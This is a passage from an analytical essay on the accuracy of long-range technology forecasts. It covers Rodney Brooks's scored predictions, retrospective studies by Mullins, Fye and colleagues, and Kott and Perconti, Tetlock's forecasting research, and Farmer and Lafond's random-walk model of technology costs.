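After decades of decline, solar costs began to fall even faster, so a modeller who had simply extended the old trend would still have been too pessimistic. The modellers' apparent reluctance to trust that trend therefore explains at most part of their error.

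Clarke's explanations are much easier to apply once the outcome is known than when making a forecast. Someone who doubted in 1960 that airliners would keep getting faster was also refusing to follow a clear trend, but was right. A forecaster who always allows for undiscovered facts can never rule anything out.

### A sceptic who gave dates

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who thinks the original Moore's law is over, made more than 40 predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he said the event would not happen before a given year. For some, he said it would happen by a given year, and for others he said only that it would not happen before 2050.

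Brooks based his dates on how much of each technology already existed. He thought electric cars and reusable rockets were relatively easy because engineers could build on decades of experience with cars and rockets. The hyperloop, which would send passengers through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, needed new inventions for almost every part, so he expected no commercial service before 2050. He also allowed for slow adoption. For example, engineers defined IPv6, a new internet addressing system, in 1996, but 99% of traffic still used the old one in 2014.

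| Prediction | Date | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
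| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models in 2023, if they count |
| Conversational agents with long-term context in use | 2025 | Disputed |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | None that Brooks accepts |
| An American rocket takes people into orbit | 2019 to 2021 | SpaceX did this in 2020 |
| A second American company does the same | By 2022 | Boeing did this in 2024 |
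| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Seven flights in 2025, then a two-year pause |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more of them early, leaving 19 open.

His forecasting was better than the car industry's. He had collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars, most made by executives around 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and by his count none of those had come true.

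Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. He admits that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had expected no earlier than 2032. He doesn't count it as fulfilling his prediction, because Waymo's staff help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where he wants. He has good evidence that the staff matter. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars kept sending them requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, and blocked streets when the answers came too slowly.

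But he did not mention remote helpers in his prediction, and passengers can now cross the city in a car with no driver. By the standard that strict graders apply to Kurzweil, this prediction was about eight years too pessimistic.

His AI predictions are harder to grade. He counts large language models as the "next big thing" he predicted, and he correctly said that someone had already published the key idea. But he predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are a form of deep learning. He also judged by 2024 that the press and researchers had moved past the Turing test, yet both Metaculus questions about AGI still included a Turing test in July 2026.

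He may have judged his prediction about conversational agents too harshly. He marked it as too optimistic because chatbots don't keep learning from what people tell them, but by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, which is at least a kind of long-term context.

Brooks's scepticism about robots has held up better. In mid-2026 he still knew of no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, or reliably helping an elderly person to wash or get out of bed. None of his AI entries covered mathematics or programming, where progress was faster than other recent forecasts predicted, so we can learn little about those fields from his record.

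He also didn't foresee how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He had made no specific prediction about it, so this doesn't count against his score.

Brooks's wording also helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that date, so it stays correct if the event never happens. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars also gives a latest year. When he gave a latest year for a new product or service, he was often too optimistic, as with Boeing's first crewed flight and weekly tourist flights. Blue Origin, the company most likely to offer weekly flights, paused its tourist flights in January 2026 to concentrate on the Moon.

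### Sceptics who were right

Brooks fixed his list before he knew the results, so it includes both his successes and his failures. Collections of famous mistakes leave out the sceptics who were right, so a collection of ten mistaken sceptics doesn't show whether they came from a group of twenty or a thousand.

Newcomb was right about airships in the same 1901 article, though people who still quote his line about the insect ignore this forecast. He thought inventors might learn to steer airships, but doubted they would ever be an ordinary way to carry passengers and freight, because they would be far bulkier than a train with the same load and meet much more air resistance. German airships did carry passengers across the Atlantic, but the service ended after the Hindenburg burned in 1937.

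In the early 1960s, Bo Lundberg, head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, warned that sonic booms would make supersonic airliners unacceptable over land. Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered service, and they flew supersonically almost entirely over the sea.

In 1955 Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years. People remember his optimistic forecast, but they don't quote the engineers who made the obvious objection that a reactor needs heavy shielding.

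Sceptics who say "never" are at a further disadvantage, because one working machine can disprove their forecast, which can never be confirmed. Setting a date partly solves this, since a prediction that something won't happen before 2050 can be confirmed in 2050. Brooks marked his hyperloop prediction correct 26 years early, after the best-known company working on the idea closed at the end of 2023.

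## What studies of many forecasts found

A few researchers have collected large numbers of old forecasts and scored each collection by a single rule, to avoid picking out famous successes and failures. The success rates they found range from 14% to 76%, because they collected different forecasts and defined success differently.

### Two studies with the same rule

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) analysed about 300 forecasts. The work began as a project for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was wrong by no more than 30% of the horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year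 Horizon*, report that about 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones.

Luke Muehlhauser then commissioned a second study from the same firm for Open Philanthropy, covering only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including the RAND survey, *The Year 2000*, two NASA reports and several United Nations projections. The forecasts cover population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins's team could establish what had happened for only 435 of them, of which 152 (35%) succeeded.

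Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 successes out of 91. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% at similar horizons in the earlier study. The firm used the same rule both times, so the difference probably comes from the choice of documents. In Mullins's sample, the two NASA reports had 34 successes from 65 forecasts, while the RAND survey had 11 from 61.

### Does accuracy fall with distance?

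Mullins found no significant difference in success between forecasts ten years ahead and those more than 20 years ahead, and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But her rule is more generous to distant forecasts, allowing a window of seven years for a ten-year forecast and 19 years for a 30-year forecast.

She also calculated how often a random guess would succeed. If an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the chance that it falls in the window is:

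(1 + 0.6 × horizon in years) / 59

Averaged over horizons from one to 36 years, the formula gives 21%, which she used as her benchmark. But it gives very different benchmarks for short and long horizons. The last column of the table shows the benchmark for each group separately, assuming that horizons are evenly spread within the group.

| Horizon | Successes | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
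| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 31% |

Forecasts ten years ahead did nearly three times as well as guessing, but those more than 20 years ahead did only slightly better than guessing. By this measure, accuracy does fall over longer time spans, as Fye and colleagues had found. However, guessing is a crude benchmark, because it treats a city's population and a new kind of satellite as equally likely to reach the forecast level in any year.

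### Trends against experts

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Numerical methods best predicted when something would happen, and experts best predicted whether it would happen at all.

In Mullins's larger study, experts did badly at both. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and 12 forecasts that missed by more than 23 years.

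| Method | Succeeded | Had happened by 2018 | Average error for events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Computer models | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Asking experts | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Mullins concluded that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. But nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND survey, and all the forecasts in the second row came from one NASA report. These documents also differ in what they tried to forecast. RAND asked its experts about things like controlling the weather, while the United Nations extended trends in urban population. The UN's demographers would probably have done worse on RAND's questions.

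The scoring also put RAND at a disadvantage. Mullins's rules exclude any forecast with a stated probability between 40% and 60%, which should have removed the dates to which RAND's panel gave a 50% chance. Even a perfectly calibrated panel would have scored poorly, because the middle half of RAND's answers typically spanned a period as long as the forecast horizon, while the scoring window was only 60% as long. If real events had been as spread out as the answers, about a third would have fallen inside the window, or half where Mullins used the panel's own range. RAND's actual score was still much lower, at 18%.

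Mullins also concluded that every method beats a random guess, although the experts scored 17% and guessing scored 21%. She had only tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being better than guessing. In an appendix that includes the 12 extreme misses, the experts scored 15%. If they were as good as guessing, they would score that low only about 4% of the time.

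### Military technology

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher score. They collected 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. They excluded naval and air technology; nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; and anything too vague or secret to check.

Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from public information, with at least four grading each one. A statement counted as true if someone, anywhere in the world, had built the system and proved it in tests, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. Graders could also give partial credit. When they disagreed, the final grade followed the prevailing view, with extra weight given to those who knew the field best.

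The average score was 0.76 out of 1, and 81% of the statements were at least half true. For 89% of the statements, researchers had made significant progress in the predicted direction and were still working on it. This is a much weaker test, since a laboratory can keep funding a weapon for decades without getting it to work.

Forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical equipment:

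| Field | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 statements in the first three rows averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 in the other rows. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It agrees with Albright's finding for *The Year 2000*, and with Fye and colleagues, who found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies.

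The overall average is harder to interpret because many of the statements were easy to get right. One was "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", from a book published in 2000. Another was that satellites and radar aircraft would track enemy forces, which they had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. The list also includes contradictory forecasts from different writers. One expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft, and another expected no laser weapons on aircraft, so at least one had to be wrong.

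The study was strict in treating cautious statements, such as that a technology might be possible if research went well, as plain predictions that it would exist. The graders also finished in 2018, two years before the deadline, so some technologies may have arrived too late to count.

Kott and Perconti themselves were more concerned that they hadn't counted the technologies nobody predicted. An army can suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from counting on one that never arrives. The other evaluations also leave out unpredicted technologies.

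### The same forecast under different rules

Suppose someone in 1990 predicted a new weapon for 2020, and a company demonstrated a working version in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the weapon existed by the deadline. It would fail under the 30% rule because the window opens in 2011. If the weapon instead arrived in 2028, both results would be reversed.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | What counts as success | Result |
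|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Mostly up to 20 years | The event happens within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | About 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | 10 years or more | The same, or within the forecast's own range of dates | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on land warfare | 20 to 30 years | A proven system exists by the deadline, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

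The 76% therefore mainly measures whether something could be built by a certain time, while the 14% and 35% measure whether it happened near a particular year. The lower figures are more relevant to predicted dates for computers overtaking the brain, because those predictions also name a particular year. They still don't give the probability that any one date is right, because the success rate varies so much between documents.

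### Do forecasts err early or late?

Studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues found that forecast dates are as likely to be too early as too late. But these results leave out events that haven't happened. In Mullins's main analysis, 187 of the 423 forecast events still hadn't happened by 2018.

Some of those 187 events can no longer happen, such as an economy growing by 4% a year until 2000. Many of the others are technologies that had missed their dates but may still arrive. If even half of the 187 belong in this second group, forecasters named dates that were too early much more often than too late.

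Two-thirds of the events that the experts predicted had not happened. Those that had happened came an average of about six years earlier than predicted, which misleadingly makes the experts look pessimistic. Some of these "early" events had happened before the forecast was made. RAND's experts, for example, expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but Mullins's researchers pointed out that the bazooka dates from 1942 and suspected that they had misunderstood what the experts meant.

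### Muehlhauser's objections

Muehlhauser reviewed such studies for Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, but concluded that they had taught him little of value. Besides the vague wording and missing baselines already mentioned, he found that even precise forecasts can be hard to check when nobody has kept suitable records. Forecasters also seldom state probabilities or have a strong reason to be accurate. The studies can't show which methods caused better results, and old forecasts may be too different from the ones people need today.

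Vagueness affects all three evaluations. Only 22% of the forecasts that Mullins's researchers checked needed no interpretation, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. One RAND forecast for 2000 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available", which could mean one universal vaccine or wide access to many ordinary ones. Kott and Perconti removed the vaguest statements, but their graders still had to guess what the writers meant.

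Mullins's study has a different problem with precise forecasts, because it treats each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1972 document predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast counts as a success under the 30% rule. Another document forecast the area of the world's farmland in 2000. Farmland had first reached that area in 1969, so the forecast counts as 31 years off, even though it may have been only slightly wrong about the area. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

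None of the three evaluations measures calibration. Two of them use random guessing as a baseline, but Muehlhauser doesn't find it convincing. A smaller study that Kott and Perconti cite has a better baseline. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

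The objection about relevance applies less to Kott and Perconti's evaluation, since they graded the kind of forecast that an army uses to plan its research. But the objection about incentives applies to all of the evaluations. Most of the forecasters had no reason to think that anyone would score their forecasts decades later, and the novelist was trying to entertain his readers.

### Tetlock's long-range questions

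Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting avoid most of these problems. He asked precise questions with a fixed set of answers, collected probabilities, and told the forecasters he would score them, though anonymously. Because the answers covered every possibility, he could also calculate how well random guessing would do.

Most of the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book were for only three to five years ahead, because few of the longer ones had come due. People still often cite the book as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Tetlock did write that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed.

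In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. The questions were about things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders lie. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in short-range forecasts.

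How far ahead forecasts are useful depends on the subject, and may also depend on the forecaster's skill. In a later tournament that Tetlock helped run, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. The best group, called superforecasters, did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Open Philanthropy notes that their accuracy could still decline slowly over longer periods, but a year is too short to tell.

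Few of Tetlock's questions were about new technology, so his results are better evidence about the value of precise questions and stated probabilities than about how well people predict when something will be invented.

### Treating cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond avoid the problems of wording and motivation by using a formula to forecast costs. This is the random walk described earlier, in which the natural logarithm of cost changes each year by an average step plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error after t years is:

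K² × (t + t²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, measured as a standard deviation, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to calculate the average. The first term, t, comes from shocks adding up. The second, t²/m, comes from a small error in the average that is repeated every year, and it is the larger term when the forecast extends more than m years ahead.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past data, at horizons of up to 20 years, using only the five latest yearly changes each time. The squared errors grew with distance as expected but were about twice as large as the formula implied. The reason seems to be that a good year for costs tends to follow another good year. They allowed for this with a number θ, set to 0.63 to match the errors:

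K² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

Adding more past data made the forecasts better, so the formula works best for a technology with a long record.

### The range of dates after 20 years

Transistors are an example of a fast-improving technology. In the paper's data, which cover 38 years, the natural logarithm of their cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, so the cost fell by about 39% a year. The yearly changes in the logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.24. If the trend continues for 20 years, the cost will fall by a factor of about 22,000.

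With 37 yearly changes to learn from, t + t²/m comes to 30.8. The correction for related shocks raises that to about 57, and the standard error is:

0.24 × √57 ≈ 1.8

A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, or 3.55 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 35. After 20 years, the cost could therefore have fallen by a factor of about 630 to 770,000.

The range looks much smaller when expressed in years. The logarithm of the cost falls by 0.50 a year, so an error of 3.55 equals about seven years of progress. Solving the formula for the date at which the cost has fallen by a factor of 22,000 gives a 95% range of about 14 to 29 years. The range extends further on the late side because errors keep growing for as long as the technology is late. A forecaster who made this calculation in 2026 and got 2046 should therefore give a range of 2040 to 2055.

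Dates are harder to predict for technologies that improve slowly. The logarithm of solar panel costs fell by 0.10 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.15, so the same calculation gives an error worth about 23 years of progress. The shocks to solar costs were smaller than those to transistor costs, but each one set the technology back by more years. A fast trend soon makes up for a bad year, which may be one reason forecasts about computing do better than others.

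Kurzweil made his forecast for 2049 in 2001, 48 years ahead. If computing speed per dollar behaved like the cost of transistors, a trend that pointed to 2049 would have a 95% range from about 2038 to 2066. Calculating this range applies the formula far beyond the 20 years of the main tests. It also assumes that Kurzweil used the right growth rate, and his formula has growth speeding up.

### How far to trust the formula

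Farmer and Lafond address more of Muehlhauser's objections than the three evaluations do. Their forecasts are precise and include probabilities. Their formula can serve as a baseline for other methods, and it doesn't rely on the judgment of people with a vested interest. They note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

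However, they used some hindsight in choosing the technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, which they could know only from the full record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave it out, so the published errors are probably too small for a technology whose future is still unknown.

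Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. Beyond that, they tended to be slightly too optimistic, with costs falling a little more slowly than the formula predicted, though few of the technologies had long enough records to test this well. Each year's forecast can be compared with an actual cost, so this result doesn't depend on waiting for an event to happen, as Mullins's averages do.

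The biggest limitation is that the formula predicts only cost, so it can't date anything that also depends on new software.

### Newer work on costs

The same group has tested whether knowing a product's total past production improves forecasts of its cost. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues found that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than a trend over time. The two methods also tend to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them gives little extra reason to believe a forecast.

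Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts and formulas more fairly than Mullins could, because both had forecast the same energy costs for 2019. The formulas did better overall, but both underestimated progress for almost every technology.

Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of the group's research and lists an unfinished paper on how predictably technologies spread. A reliable method for predicting this spread would help with forecasts of wide use, such as Uber's.
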